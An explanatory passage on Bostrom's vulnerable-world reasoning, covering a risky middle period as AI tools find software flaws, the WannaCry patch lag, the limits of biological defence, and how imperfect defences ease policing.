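
The program becomes much less safe as the figure rises from 10% to 50%, then far safer as it rises to 99%. AI tools could take software through both stages, and the dangerous middle might last for years. A flaw can also remain unrepaired on many computers after it is found. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry worm used, but in May the worm infected more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

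Bostrom supports developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, but he does not think this is enough if attackers keep their advantage permanently. Nobody has found a way to protect a city from a nuclear explosion inside it. Biology may be similar, because we cannot update human bodies the way we update software, and someone designing a pathogen could try to make it evade existing vaccines. Any warning system that relied on sick people going to hospital would also fail against a disease that spread for weeks before causing symptoms.

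Even imperfect defences would make policing easier. In the earlier example of 50 would-be attackers, states had to stop about 99.8% of attempts to keep the chance of any success at 10%. If better defences let civilisation survive two successful attacks but not three, states would need to stop only about 97.8% to keep the chance of disaster at about the same level. They could miss about ten times as many attempts, so ordinary police work might be enough, without making everyone wear a camera.
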